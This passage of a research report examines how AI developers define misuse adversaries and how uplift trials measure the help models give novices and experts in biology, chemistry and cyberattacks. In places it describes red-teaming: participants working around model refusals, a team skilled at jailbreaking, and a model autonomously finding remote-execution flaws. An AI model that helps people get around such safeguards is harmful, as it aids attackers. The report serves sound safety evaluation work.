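| Microsoft (February 2025) | Medium-skilled to PhD-level (CBRN); low-skilled to well-resourced expert (cyber) | CBRN and cyber misuse | – | Extrapolate to the resources actors have |
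| Amazon (February 2025) | Non-expert (CBRN); undergraduate-level (cyber) | CBRN and cyber misuse | Publicly available tools, in its CBRN study | – |
| Magic (July 2024) | Undergraduate level, three months, $1 million of compute (cyber) | Breaking critical infrastructure | – | – |

These descriptions cannot be put on a single scale, because the companies rank people by different attributes. Zhang's examples include a radicalised graduate researcher with a place in a university laboratory and less than $1,000. Google DeepMind would class this person as a low-resourced actor. Microsoft might call them medium-skilled or expert, depending on how far they are through a doctorate. OpenAI's wording leaves it unclear whether they are an advanced novice or a junior expert.

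Frameworks can also use different labels for the same person. A biology graduate with no practical experience could count as a "novice" for OpenAI, an individual with a "basic" background for Anthropic and a "medium-skilled" actor for Microsoft. A reader who compared only the labels might conclude that Microsoft had set its threshold for a stronger adversary.

### How much elicitation each company promises

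OpenAI intends its evaluations to approximate the full capability that the adversary in its threat model could extract, aiming for "the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors". It promises to test with the strongest settings, the best scaffolds available at the time and a version of the model that almost never refuses. It would add fine-tuning if it planned to release the weights.

For the High threshold in biology, this combines a novice's domain skill with the elicitation skill of a very good engineer. That is a cautious choice, and it comes closer to the best-elicited adversary than any other promise in the table. However, OpenAI gives no number of attempts, tokens or hours. It also doesn't say how far into the tail of the population "expected" extends, which matters because the most capable 1% of adversaries may get much more from a model than the most capable 10%.

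Microsoft promises, in a passage quoted by Zhang, that "[r]esources applied to elicitation should be extrapolated out to those available to actors". It can therefore run a modest test and estimate what an adversary with more resources would achieve, without spending a state's budget. A good estimate would need results at several budgets and some reason to think that the trend continues. Extrapolation also cannot reveal a capability that appears only with a method nobody tried.

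Consider a hypothetical model whose developer will not release its weights openly. It completes 20% of a set of tasks with plain prompts, 45% with the best scaffold, and 70% after $500,000 of fine-tuning. OpenAI's rule would give a result of 45%. Microsoft's might give 20% for a low-skilled actor and 70% for a well-resourced expert who could get the model fine-tuned.

Meta says it will model "competent, incentivized adversaries" suited to the way it deploys a model, and will consider costs as well as access to compute, restricted materials and laboratories. Its promise covers more of an actor profile than the other two because it includes infrastructure. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, lists prompt engineering, fine-tuning and agents' use of tools. It is easy to check whether an evaluator used these methods, but an evaluator could use all three while doing very little work on any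 of them.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act imposes legal duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Providers can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Signing is optional, but a provider that doesn't sign must show compliance in some other way.

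Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, signatories agree to elicit a model's capabilities with state-of-the-art methods, such as scaffolds, fine-tuning and extra computing power during testing, to reduce the risk of underestimating the model. At a minimum, they must match the realistic elicitation capabilities of the misuse actors relevant to each risk scenario, and the context in which they expect people to use the model. This ties the amount of elicitation to an actor, as Microsoft does. The provider still chooses the actor, so a provider that assumes a weak adversary has less to match.

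The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has drafted voluntary guidance, NIST AI 800-1, on misuse of powerful general-purpose models. The second draft, from January 2025, advises developers to identify likely threat actors and to consider how those actors could increase a model's capabilities, for instance by fine-tuning it or giving it tools.

California's SB 53 legally requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks, and the state can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The rule may also discourage precision, because it is easier to show that a company broke a promise to run 100 attempts per task than a promise of "appropriate" elicitation.

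OpenAI's strongest promise on elicitation, to aim for the high end of what threat actors could do, is in its *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI (2026) calls that document the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks, including practices beyond current legal requirements. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is its official framework under SB 53 and its public summary for the EU. In that document's chapter on risk assessment, OpenAI mentions "state-of-the-art evaluations" and warns that a single round of elicitation gives only a lower bound, but does not repeat the aim of reaching the high end. Anthropic (2026) calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a "voluntary framework". It also has a second document for compliance, in which Zhang found the same descriptions of the basic-background and expert-backed actors.

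### "Expert" and "well-resourced"

Many frameworks commit the developer to realistic testing, but Zhang argues that a test can be realistic only in relation to a particular actor. If the developer leaves the actor vague, nobody outside the company can check the claim that the testing is realistic. Zhang asks what qualifies someone as an expert, what separates medium skill from low skill, and what it means to be well-resourced.

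The complaint about skill applies to some companies more than others. Microsoft defines an expert by PhD-level education, but a doctorate is a poor measure of practical ability, as the sub-experts in Ouagrham-Gormley's history of weapons programmes show. The complaint about resources applies more widely. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all use the phrase "well-resourced", but none of the descriptions in Zhang's survey gives a sum. On RAND's scale, the phrase could describe a criminal syndicate with $1 million or a state operation with $1 billion.

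Developers whose models are easiest to misuse have published the least about their adversaries. Zhang found that major open-weight developers such as MiniMax and DeepSeek have largely not described theirs in public.

Stelling and colleagues, at the non-profit SaferAI, graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. This is a more useful benchmark for judging effort than 100%, because at least one company has already promised each practice it counts. Such a company would have scored lowest, at 39%, in the area that includes capability thresholds, risk analysis and evaluation.

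All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because their thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. Stelling and colleagues also object to phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" in commitments as important as pausing development. A vague description of the adversary makes this worse, because a framework hardly constrains a company that can decide after a test who counts as an expert and what response is appropriate.

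The grades measure whether a company has written down a commitment, not whether the commitment is good or the company keeps it. They also predate the 2026 revisions by Anthropic and Meta. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a field with far less experience than aviation. In 2025, AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* reached a similar verdict, calling the new version clearly better than its predecessor but "underspecified".

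### Why developers rely on judgment and withhold detail

Developers have reasons not to use a formula to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold. OpenAI first runs automated tests with pass marks set in advance. It then makes a "holistic judgment" that can draw on expert red-teaming (specialists trying to get harmful help from a model), laboratory studies and doubts about the tests. The automated tests are proxies, so a high score doesn't prove that a real person could cause harm. A low score can help to rule out a threshold, but only if the testers drew out the model's abilities well enough, and OpenAI regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on those abilities.

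Judgment can make a company more cautious. In August 2026 OpenAI combined its test results with expert assessments and said it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity. More than three weeks later, it concluded that the model had. According to Zhang, Anthropic also could not confidently rule out in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction, and it warned that clear answers might soon be impossible with existing methods. But judgment also allows a company to be less cautious. At OpenAI, the company's leadership can reject an internal safety group's recommendations on safeguards.

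Developers also withhold details of their tests. OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise published results to protect safety or intellectual property, and Anthropic's policy has a section on redactions. Zhang accepts that secrecy may keep dangerous information from spreading, but points out that it also makes a test's quality harder to verify.

That is a good reason to withhold test questions and model answers in biology, but a much weaker reason to withhold the actor profile. An attacker gains nothing useful from learning that a company tested for two science graduates with $20,000 and three months, and Magic has already published a similar profile. OpenAI says it cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, so a private company would have difficulty testing for even a well-defined nuclear adversary.

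## Trials with novices and ordinary users

Several company frameworks describe an adversary with little training in the relevant field. To learn what such a person could do with a model, evaluators can run a *human uplift trial*, in which people with a similar background attempt a harmless version of the task. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running such trials. The 16 studies they discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and seven were about misuse by an attacker.

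### How a trial works

Evaluators recruit people who fit a profile, screen out those who know too much or too little, and randomly assign the rest to two groups. The control group usually has the internet without AI tools, and the other group has the internet and a model. In a large enough trial, random assignment spreads differences in intelligence, patience and manual skill roughly evenly between the groups. Both groups get the same task and amount of time. Assessors score the results, ideally without knowing who had the model, and compare the groups.

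In the notation used earlier, the control group's success rate estimates p₀(a). The other group's rate estimates p(a, e), averaged over whatever methods the participants used.

Researchers report the comparison in several ways, and the choice can make the same result look large or small. The archive's volunteers transcribed 40% of entries correctly without a model and 70% with one. That is a difference of 30 percentage points, or a *risk ratio* of 1.75 (70 divided by 40). The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) rose from 40/60 to 70/30, an *odds ratio* of 3.5.

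Participants in these trials know whether they are using a chatbot, unlike patients in a placebo-controlled drug trial, so part of any measured effect may come from what they expect AI to do for them. Paskov and colleagues point out that evaluators can treat this effect either as a distortion to remove or as a normal part of how people use AI.

### Choices that define the adversary

Evaluators cannot recruit real attackers, so they use students, professionals or specialists, whose motives, incentives and constraints differ systematically from an attacker's. In designing the rest of the trial, evaluators also make assumptions about the adversary, whether or not they write them down.

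The uplift that a trial finds may depend on how well the adversary uses AI. An interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a person who had never used generative AI would probably show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning about it. The interviewees suggested screening recruits for skill with AI, training everyone beforehand, balancing experience across the groups, or adjusting for it in the analysis. Balancing and adjusting only make the comparison fairer, whereas screening and training change which adversary the trial represents, because they raise the minimum AI skill among participants.

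Evaluators also have to decide whether to leave the safeguards on. A trial with safeguards measures what a novice can do through the product, while a trial without them comes closer to measuring what a novice could do with an open-weight model or a successful jailbreak. The trial's length limits how long the modelled adversary can persist, and the rules on talking to other people determine whether the adversary works alone. Pay affects motivation, since participants who earn the same hourly wage whether they succeed or fail have little reason to persist with a hard problem.

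The control group is becoming harder to define. Search engines now include AI summaries, and programmers had automatic code completion before they had chatbots, so a control group always has some technology. Some of the researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested that evaluators say exactly what the model is replacing. Control participants can also cheat easily, since a chatbot is much easier to get than an experimental drug. The interviewees also suggested restricted laptops and an "amnesty" after the trial, in which participants can admit to cheating without penalty.

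There may be many routes to the same harm, but a trial usually has the resources to test only one. One interviewee warned that finding no uplift on that route does not rule out uplift on the others.

### The wet-lab trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, reports the largest public trial of novices in a physical biology laboratory as of February 2026. The trial ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025, with 153 participants. It excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so many of them already knew some of the theory.

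All participants first took a four-hour course on using language models. An independent statistician then assigned 76 people to the internet alone and 77 to the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, separate filters that screen for dangerous content. Unlike a helpful-only model, a model without these filters can still refuse a request if it was trained to.

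Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks. The middle three (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) were the core tasks, and together they stood in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The instructions gave goals but no methods, and participants had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. They could not email anyone, post questions online or study the subject outside the sessions. The staff who scored the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

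In the group with models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference was not statistically significant (risk ratio 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, though again none of the differences was significant. The largest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and significant. That comparison is weaker evidence because people dropped out after random assignment, and those who stayed may differ between the groups. Participants with models also finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21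 of them.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also ran an unplanned analysis that combined results from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. Under the model, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval) and an 86% probability that the effect is positive. The equivalent estimate for completing the whole core sequence was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

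The usage records help explain why the gains were small. Participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image, even though the work included judging cell health by eye. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to get them right. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, and those without became more convinced that models would have helped them.

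In terms of Zhang's table of attributes, this adversary is a lone person with basic AI skills, some knowledge of biology and about two months to spend. The adversary also has access to a fully equipped laboratory and free materials, which few lone novices have. Hong and colleagues left out the work of setting up a laboratory and obtaining supplies, and they caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

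### What 153 people could reveal

Hong and colleagues designed the trial to detect a much larger effect. From pilot simulations, they assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models would complete the core sequence. With those rates, about 75 people per group would give a 90% chance of detecting the difference. In a separate survey, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that the two rates would be 12% and 27%. The actual rates were far lower, and so few people completed the sequence that comparing the groups on this outcome revealed little.

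If the models had doubled a novice's odds of success, the trial would probably have missed it. Given the internet group's completion rate of 6.6%, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised completion to between 17% and 18%. By the standard formula for comparing two rates, a trial would need more than 400 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds from 6.6%.

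The upper end of the confidence interval corresponds to a completion rate of about 17% with models, well below the 40% that the designers had planned for. The result is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not enable most novices, or even a large minority, to finish this sequence in eight weeks, but only weak evidence that the models made no difference.

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists a baseline for novices among the trial's main contributions, because experts had disagreed about how much novices could do without AI. METR says the baseline would make a future result, such as an uplift of 15 percentage points, easier to interpret. A trial of the same size would detect an uplift that large about four times in five. METR recommends running new trials every six months and says the main obstacle is finding people who can organise them, rather than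 money.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* makes the opposite recommendation. After trying out a laboratory protocol on volunteers, its researchers concluded that formal hypothesis tests make no sense for uplift studies, and that evaluators should describe in detail how AI changes the way people work. Such detail was useful in the larger trial, where the average effect would not have revealed the wrong DNA sequences or the unused image uploads. But a description of a few volunteers does not show how often novices succeed, and a threshold for novices depends partly on that rate.

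### Larger gains on written tasks

Novices gained far more from models in Zhang and colleagues' study of computer-based biology problems. The researchers, from Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley, divided 57 novices into two cohorts. Ten people without a science background answered written questions over two months, alternating between having models and having only the internet. The other 47, who had scientific training and programming experience, mostly completed one long coding task each, with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for some problems.

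Novices with models were about three and a half times as accurate, with adjusted accuracy rising from about 5% to just over 17%. The study's headline figure of 4.16 times as accurate is actually an odds ratio, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The average score rose from 0.051 to 0.277 on a test of practical virology and from 0.104 to 0.413 on a test about human pathogens.

The exception was a long virology problem, on which novices scored 0.534 with models and 0.582 without them. Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the scientific paper that underlies the problem. They think this removed the literature search, a step where models could have helped. If so, the result shows how strongly uplift depends on what the control group already has.

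The written results come from only ten people, and the researchers alternated them between conditions in a fixed order instead of assigning them at random. Each person served as their own comparison, so differences in ability matter less than they would between two groups of five, but the sample is still narrow. The participants were also overconfident. Even when novices with models said they were completely certain, their average score was only about 0.45. An adversary with the same tendency could spend weeks on a plan that contains a basic error.

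The UK AI Security Institute measured performance on a different written task. According to CSIS, the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with a frontier model as for non-experts with only the internet. How much this raises the success rate depends on the rate without the model. A 5% rate would rise to about 20%, and a 50% rate to about 82%. CSIS notes that participants wrote the protocols but did not carry them out.

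Anthropic ran earlier trials in which novices planned how to acquire a biological weapon, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and then the Claude 4 models in 2025. Zhang and colleagues say these trials found notable uplift, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. They also note that earlier uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants. The trials are historically important because a company acted on them, but outsiders can't easily assess the evidence. Paskov and colleagues cite Anthropic as an example of a developer that omits key details of its methods for safety reasons.

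### Two trials with newer models

Later trials have varied greatly in size. For the Amazon study, Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people, of whom over 2,000 registered. After checking each person's background by hand, they had 527 usable "red teams" across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks. They divided these among three experimental conditions, an average of about 44 per condition in each domain. The study is much larger overall than the wet-lab trial, but each of its comparisons is smaller.

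The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial with twenty people who had no background in science or engineering and no education beyond undergraduate level. Ten used a pre-launch version of the Beam model, and ten used Kimi K3, an existing model. Their task was to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, and they did no laboratory work. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero.

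The trial was meant to inform an estimate of marginal risk, so it compares Beam with another model instead of with the internet. The report nevertheless concludes that neither model offers "material bio uplift to novice threat actors". People who score zero with a model cannot have gained anything from it on that scale, but ten people are too few to support such a general conclusion. With one success in ten, the 95% confidence interval for the share of similar people who would score above zero runs from almost nothing to about 45%. The report acknowledges that the result isn't statistically significant and covers only one pathogen.

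### Why the results differ

| Trial | Participants | Task | Safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Laboratory work over eight weeks | Classifiers off | 5.2% completed the core sequence with models, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Written and coding problems | On | About 5% accuracy without models, over 17% with them |
| UK AI Security Institute | – | Written protocol | – | 4.7 times the odds with a model |
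| Gupta and colleagues | 527 teams | CBRN tasks in four domains | Before and after extra mitigation | Material uplift in one domain before mitigation |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 20 | Written plan | – | Median score of zero with either model |

Differences between the models don't explain the gap between the first two rows, because both groups of participants used products of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Safeguards don't explain it either, since they were on in the study that found the large effect, and the classifiers were off in the one that found almost none.

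The difference between the tasks is a much better explanation for the gap between the written and laboratory results. In a written test, the novice only has to copy the model's correct answer, but in the laboratory they have to carry it out by hand, notice when it goes wrong and try again. The core sequence also counted as complete only if a participant succeeded at all three of its tasks. For growing cells alone, the odds ratio was about 1.8, well below the 4.16 and 4.7 of the written studies but far higher than the result for the full sequence would suggest.

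*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against directly comparing uplift figures from written tests, computer analyses and laboratory work. It recommends measuring separately how well people find information, plan experiments, solve problems, do the physical work and recover from failure. A developer could then tell whether a new model had removed an obstacle or only improved a step that novices could already manage.

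Models matter when evaluators compare one year's results with the next. Both studies used models from mid-2025, and participants in the wet-lab trial gained access to GPT-5 partway through. Everyone in that group got it at the same time, so the comparison remained fair, but the trial measured the effect of a changing set of products. The Beam trial shows that a newer model doesn't guarantee a higher score. Its participants used a later generation of models, but they had less education and may have had a harder task, and most of them made no progress.

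### When people do worse than the model alone

A study of medical advice shows how typical use can hide a model's capabilities. The revised version of *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) reports that Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 members of the public ten medical scenarios. Participants had to identify relevant conditions and choose an appropriate course of action. People with access to one of three language models were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, and they were worse at identifying the conditions. The models performed strongly when the researchers tested them on their own.

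In the conversations, people and models exchanged incomplete information, and people had trouble using the suggestions they received. A person might leave out a key symptom, or see the right diagnosis in a list and choose another.

Taken alone, this trial suggests that the models added nothing to the public's medical judgment. That conclusion is right for a health service that wants to put a chatbot on its website, since most of its patients will use it as these participants did. But it would be a serious mistake to infer that the models lacked medical knowledge. In the earlier notation, the trial measured an average over the methods that people actually use, and the models' scores when tested without users show that the maximum was much higher.

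The same pattern appeared in Zhang and colleagues' biology study, where models working alone often outscored the novices who had access to them. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Most tried to check what the models told them, but checking doesn't help much when the person doing it knows far less than the model.

### The typical user and the novice adversary

A novice adversary may know as little biology as a typical user and still get more out of a model. Most people stop when an answer looks good enough or the task becomes tedious. An adversary with a goal can ask the same question in twenty ways, compare several models, pay for the best one and spend evenings learning from other people's prompts. In the wet-lab trial, some participants hardly used the models, and the heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks. Those tokens would have cost less than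 $5 at the $3 per million that Zhang quotes for an open-weight model, so an adversary with very little money could use far more.

However, more use might not have helped. In the wet-lab trial, participants who used the models more heavily were not significantly more successful at growing cells, nor were those who uploaded more images. Hong and colleagues suggest that effective use may require more skill in prompting than a four-hour course can teach. But these comparisons covered only one task and were too imprecise to rule out a substantial benefit. They also cannot separate the effect of using a model from the reason for using it, because participants who are stuck may send more prompts than those who are doing well.

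Unlike a real novice adversary, the trial's participants also had a stocked laboratory, safety training and no need to hide what they were doing. An adversary would have to acquire materials without attracting attention, and would lose time if a company closed their account. The average participant is therefore weaker than the adversary in some respects and stronger in others, so no simple factor can correct the result.

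Evaluators can make a trial more representative of the adversary by paying a large bonus for success, extending the training from hours to weeks, or selecting recruits who persist at a difficult puzzle. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that they disclose as much as they safely can about how they chose the task, and collect data on participants' education, experience with AI and relevant traits. They can also report the best results alongside the average, as Zhang and colleagues did by plotting the top half of performers separately. However, the top scores in a small group are partly luck, so a developer should not treat the best participant's score as a measurement of what an adversary could achieve with the best elicitation.

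A trial can only measure how well users do with a model now, not how well they would do after several years of practice. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that people confuse the two. Later performance matters more for an open-weight model, which people may keep using for years. Giving participants extra training can roughly approximate it by bringing them up to the level of today's skilled users, but the training cannot include methods that nobody has invented yet.

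### When the model does the work

In the trials above, a person had to act on the model's output to produce a result. This is less true in cyber, where a model that can use tools may carry out an operation itself.

A trial with slightly older models still found that people mattered a great deal. RAND ran the trial for the UK AI Security Institute, which wanted to know how AI affects attackers below expert level. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted three multi-stage practice attacks, half of them with access to models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

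On the easiest attack, access to models raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with a technical background. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with models, compared with 1.4 times for the technical group. Few of these differences were statistically significant, so the results are only weak evidence that novices gain more. The models helped novices most with the first questions in each attack, and this early help may have given them the basic skills and motivation to continue.

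The safeguards slowed people down. Half of the participants with access to models met at least one refusal, and 40% of those had to send three or more follow-up messages. A determined adversary would probably persist at that point, where a typical user might give up, so refusals may hinder an attacker less than they hindered the average participant.

In Anthropic's 2026 account of Claude Mythos Preview, engineers at the company with no formal security training asked the model to find flaws that would let an attacker run programs on someone else's computer. They left it to work overnight and had a complete, working result in the morning. The account describes no contribution from the engineers beyond the request.

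If a model can reliably complete the whole task alone, p(a, e) becomes almost the same for everyone who can start it and give it a goal. The uplift is then greatest for people who could have achieved nothing without the model. A trial of how novices converse with a chatbot would not measure this uplift unless it let them hand over the whole task. Recruiting large numbers of people would also matter less, because the model's score when working alone would be a close estimate of the novice's.

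The account is an anecdote, however. It gives no number of attempts or failures and has no control group, so it shows that the result is possible but not how often it happens. The engineers may be untrained in security, but they work at the company that built the model, so they probably have far more elicitation skill than a typical novice and better access to tools and computing power. A proper test would give the same model to people outside the company, with no experience of programming or AI agents, and count how many had a working result the next morning.

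Even when an attack is fully automated, the person behind it has to get access to the model, choose a target and know what to do once inside a system. Software can often confirm immediately that a break-in has worked, so a novice doesn't need the expertise to judge the model's answer. In biology, a person has to do that check in a laboratory, and it may take weeks.

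## Tests with expert users

An expert can catch some of a model's mistakes by reading its answer, before wasting weeks on them in a laboratory. That may help an expert adversary get more out of a model than a novice does, but an expert also has less to learn from it. Evaluators recruit experts to find out which effect is larger, and use them in three easily confused roles.

Some experts sit the same exam as the model, and evaluators check whether the model beats their average score. In the notation used earlier, with b as the expert, this gives p₀(b) and a separate score for the model alone. Others take part in trials, which estimate the uplift, p(b, e) − p₀(b), by comparing experts who have the model with experts who don't. Others work as red-teamers, who play the adversary and then give an informed opinion about how much the model helped, without measuring the uplift. Zhang notes that each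 method makes different assumptions about the adversary, and that these limit what the results can show.

### Experts as a score to beat

The best-known expert score comes from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety released in 2025. It has 322 questions, many with images, about practical virology and troubleshooting laboratory procedures. Virologists set the baseline by answering questions from their own specialities with internet access, and they averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, and it beat 94% of the virologists when compared with each on only the questions that person had answered.

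Later models have scored higher. Anthropic reports 0.50 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.57 for Claude Mythos Preview and 0.56 for Claude Mythos 5, against the expert average of 0.221. These models answered questions from the whole field, while each virologist answered only a selection matched to their expertise, so this comparison is less exact than the one behind the 94% figure for o3. Versions of the test also differ. The *Beam Model Technical Report* counts 279 questions in the full set and uses only the 107 that need no images.

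How a model compares with experts also depends on the choice of baseline. OpenAI's models have beaten the median expert on some biology tests but fallen short of a score based on the experts' consensus. According to Zhang, the best models in 2025 were within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance on one test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. On the VCT, a model from the same year scored twice the expert average.

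Even when a model outscores experts in a fair comparison, the result doesn't show how much it would help an expert. Suppose a virologist answers 22 of 100 questions correctly and a model answers 56. If the model's 56 include all of hers and she copies its answers throughout, she gains 34 points. If the two sets don't overlap and she always knows which answer to trust, she gains 56 and scores 78. If she ignores the model, she gains nothing. She could also lose points by replacing correct answers with the model's wrong ones. The exam also gives her well-defined problems, whereas in a real project she would have to work out what to ask.

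The VCT score is more informative about people who know less than the experts. In the biology study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with models scored above the virologists' average on practical virology questions. Anthropic uses the VCT in this way, treating the expert average as a mark of notable capability for CB-1, its threshold for known weapons, which assumes an adversary with only a basic technical background.

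For CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic uses a harder comparison. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, had given 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology two to three hours to predict a measured property of RNA sequences and design new sequences that scored well. Mythos 5 made eight attempts, each with a two-hour limit on tool use. Its predictions beat the 90th percentile of the human participants, and its designs beat the 75th. One attempt produced a better design than any human had. Anthropic calls this kind of success necessary but insufficient for designing novel biological sequences. The result is good evidence that the model can do one specialist's task, but a team that already employs such a specialist might gain little from the model.

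### OpenAI's trial of biologists and students

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial that measured how much GPT-4 helped experts themselves. The company recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. All participants could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group also had GPT-4. They worked alone through five research tasks, each about a different stage of creating a biological threat, in sessions of up to five hours. Specialists from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote the tasks and scored the answers on ten-point scales without knowing who had used the model.

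Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. It raised average completeness scores by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. Neither group worked faster with the model. None of the differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons, although OpenAI notes that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if that had been the only comparison.

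With 25 people in each arm, the trial could detect only very large effects. By the standard formula, a single one-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. OpenAI compared five measures on five tasks in two cohorts, or 50 comparisons, and correcting for all of them would raise that difference to about 1.1 standard deviations. OpenAI also argues that conventional tests are designed to avoid false alarms, while in this field missing a real danger may be worse. That is a good reason to run a larger trial or name one main outcome in advance, but it doesn't make the 0.88-point result more certain.

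The trial cannot show whether experts gain more than students, because the two groups differed in both domain skill and the safeguards on their model. The experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with 1% of the experts'. The students were also more educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25.

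### RAND's red-team study

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, combined two of the roles by having participants play the adversary in a randomised trial. The RAND researchers formed 12 teams of three, ideally with a strategist, a biologist and someone experienced with language models. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to plan a biological attack for one of four fictional groups. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two unnamed models from summer 2023. Eight specialists in biology and security then scored the plans from 1 to 9.

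Plans made with a model averaged 3.30 and those made without one averaged 3.52, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). No plan was good enough to carry out. The published statistics imply a standard error of about 0.45 points, so the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. This is evidence against a large benefit from those models, but the test could easily have missed a modest one.

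Results from three extra teams suggest that the people mattered more than the models. Two teams had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and their plans ranked last and third from last among the 15. The third team was skilled at jailbreaking and had no biologist, yet its plan scored highest, at 5.24. Mouton and colleagues attribute its success to careful reading of the scientific literature. Its plan also did not go through the formal scoring discussion, which lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar reduction would have put it in second place.

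### Trials with Claude Mythos 5

Newer models have given experts more help, but the trials have become smaller. Anthropic tested Mythos 5, released in June 2026, by giving the model to seven chemists with PhDs and only the internet to three others. Participants with the model mostly rated its help as moderate and thought it had substituted for expertise they lacked. Anthropic reports significant uplift over the internet-only group but gives no scores for either group.

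Anthropic reported a biological trial in which five teams each had a PhD biologist, an operational expert and a skilled user of language models. The teams rated the uplift as moderate to high on most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic describes no control group, so these ratings are closer to a red-teamer's opinion than to a measurement. It also calls the teams "non-expert", apparently because a PhD in biology doesn't make someone a specialist in weapons.

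In a harmless exercise, six biologists with PhDs each spent 16 hours working with an expert in language models on protecting crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on scientific quality and feasibility. Independent experts estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

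Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That may be right, but every pair had the model, so the exercise doesn't show how large the advantage would have been without it. With only six pairs, the result could also be due to chance. If all six were equally good, generalists would take the top two places one time in five.

### Red-teamers' ratings and the CB-2 decision

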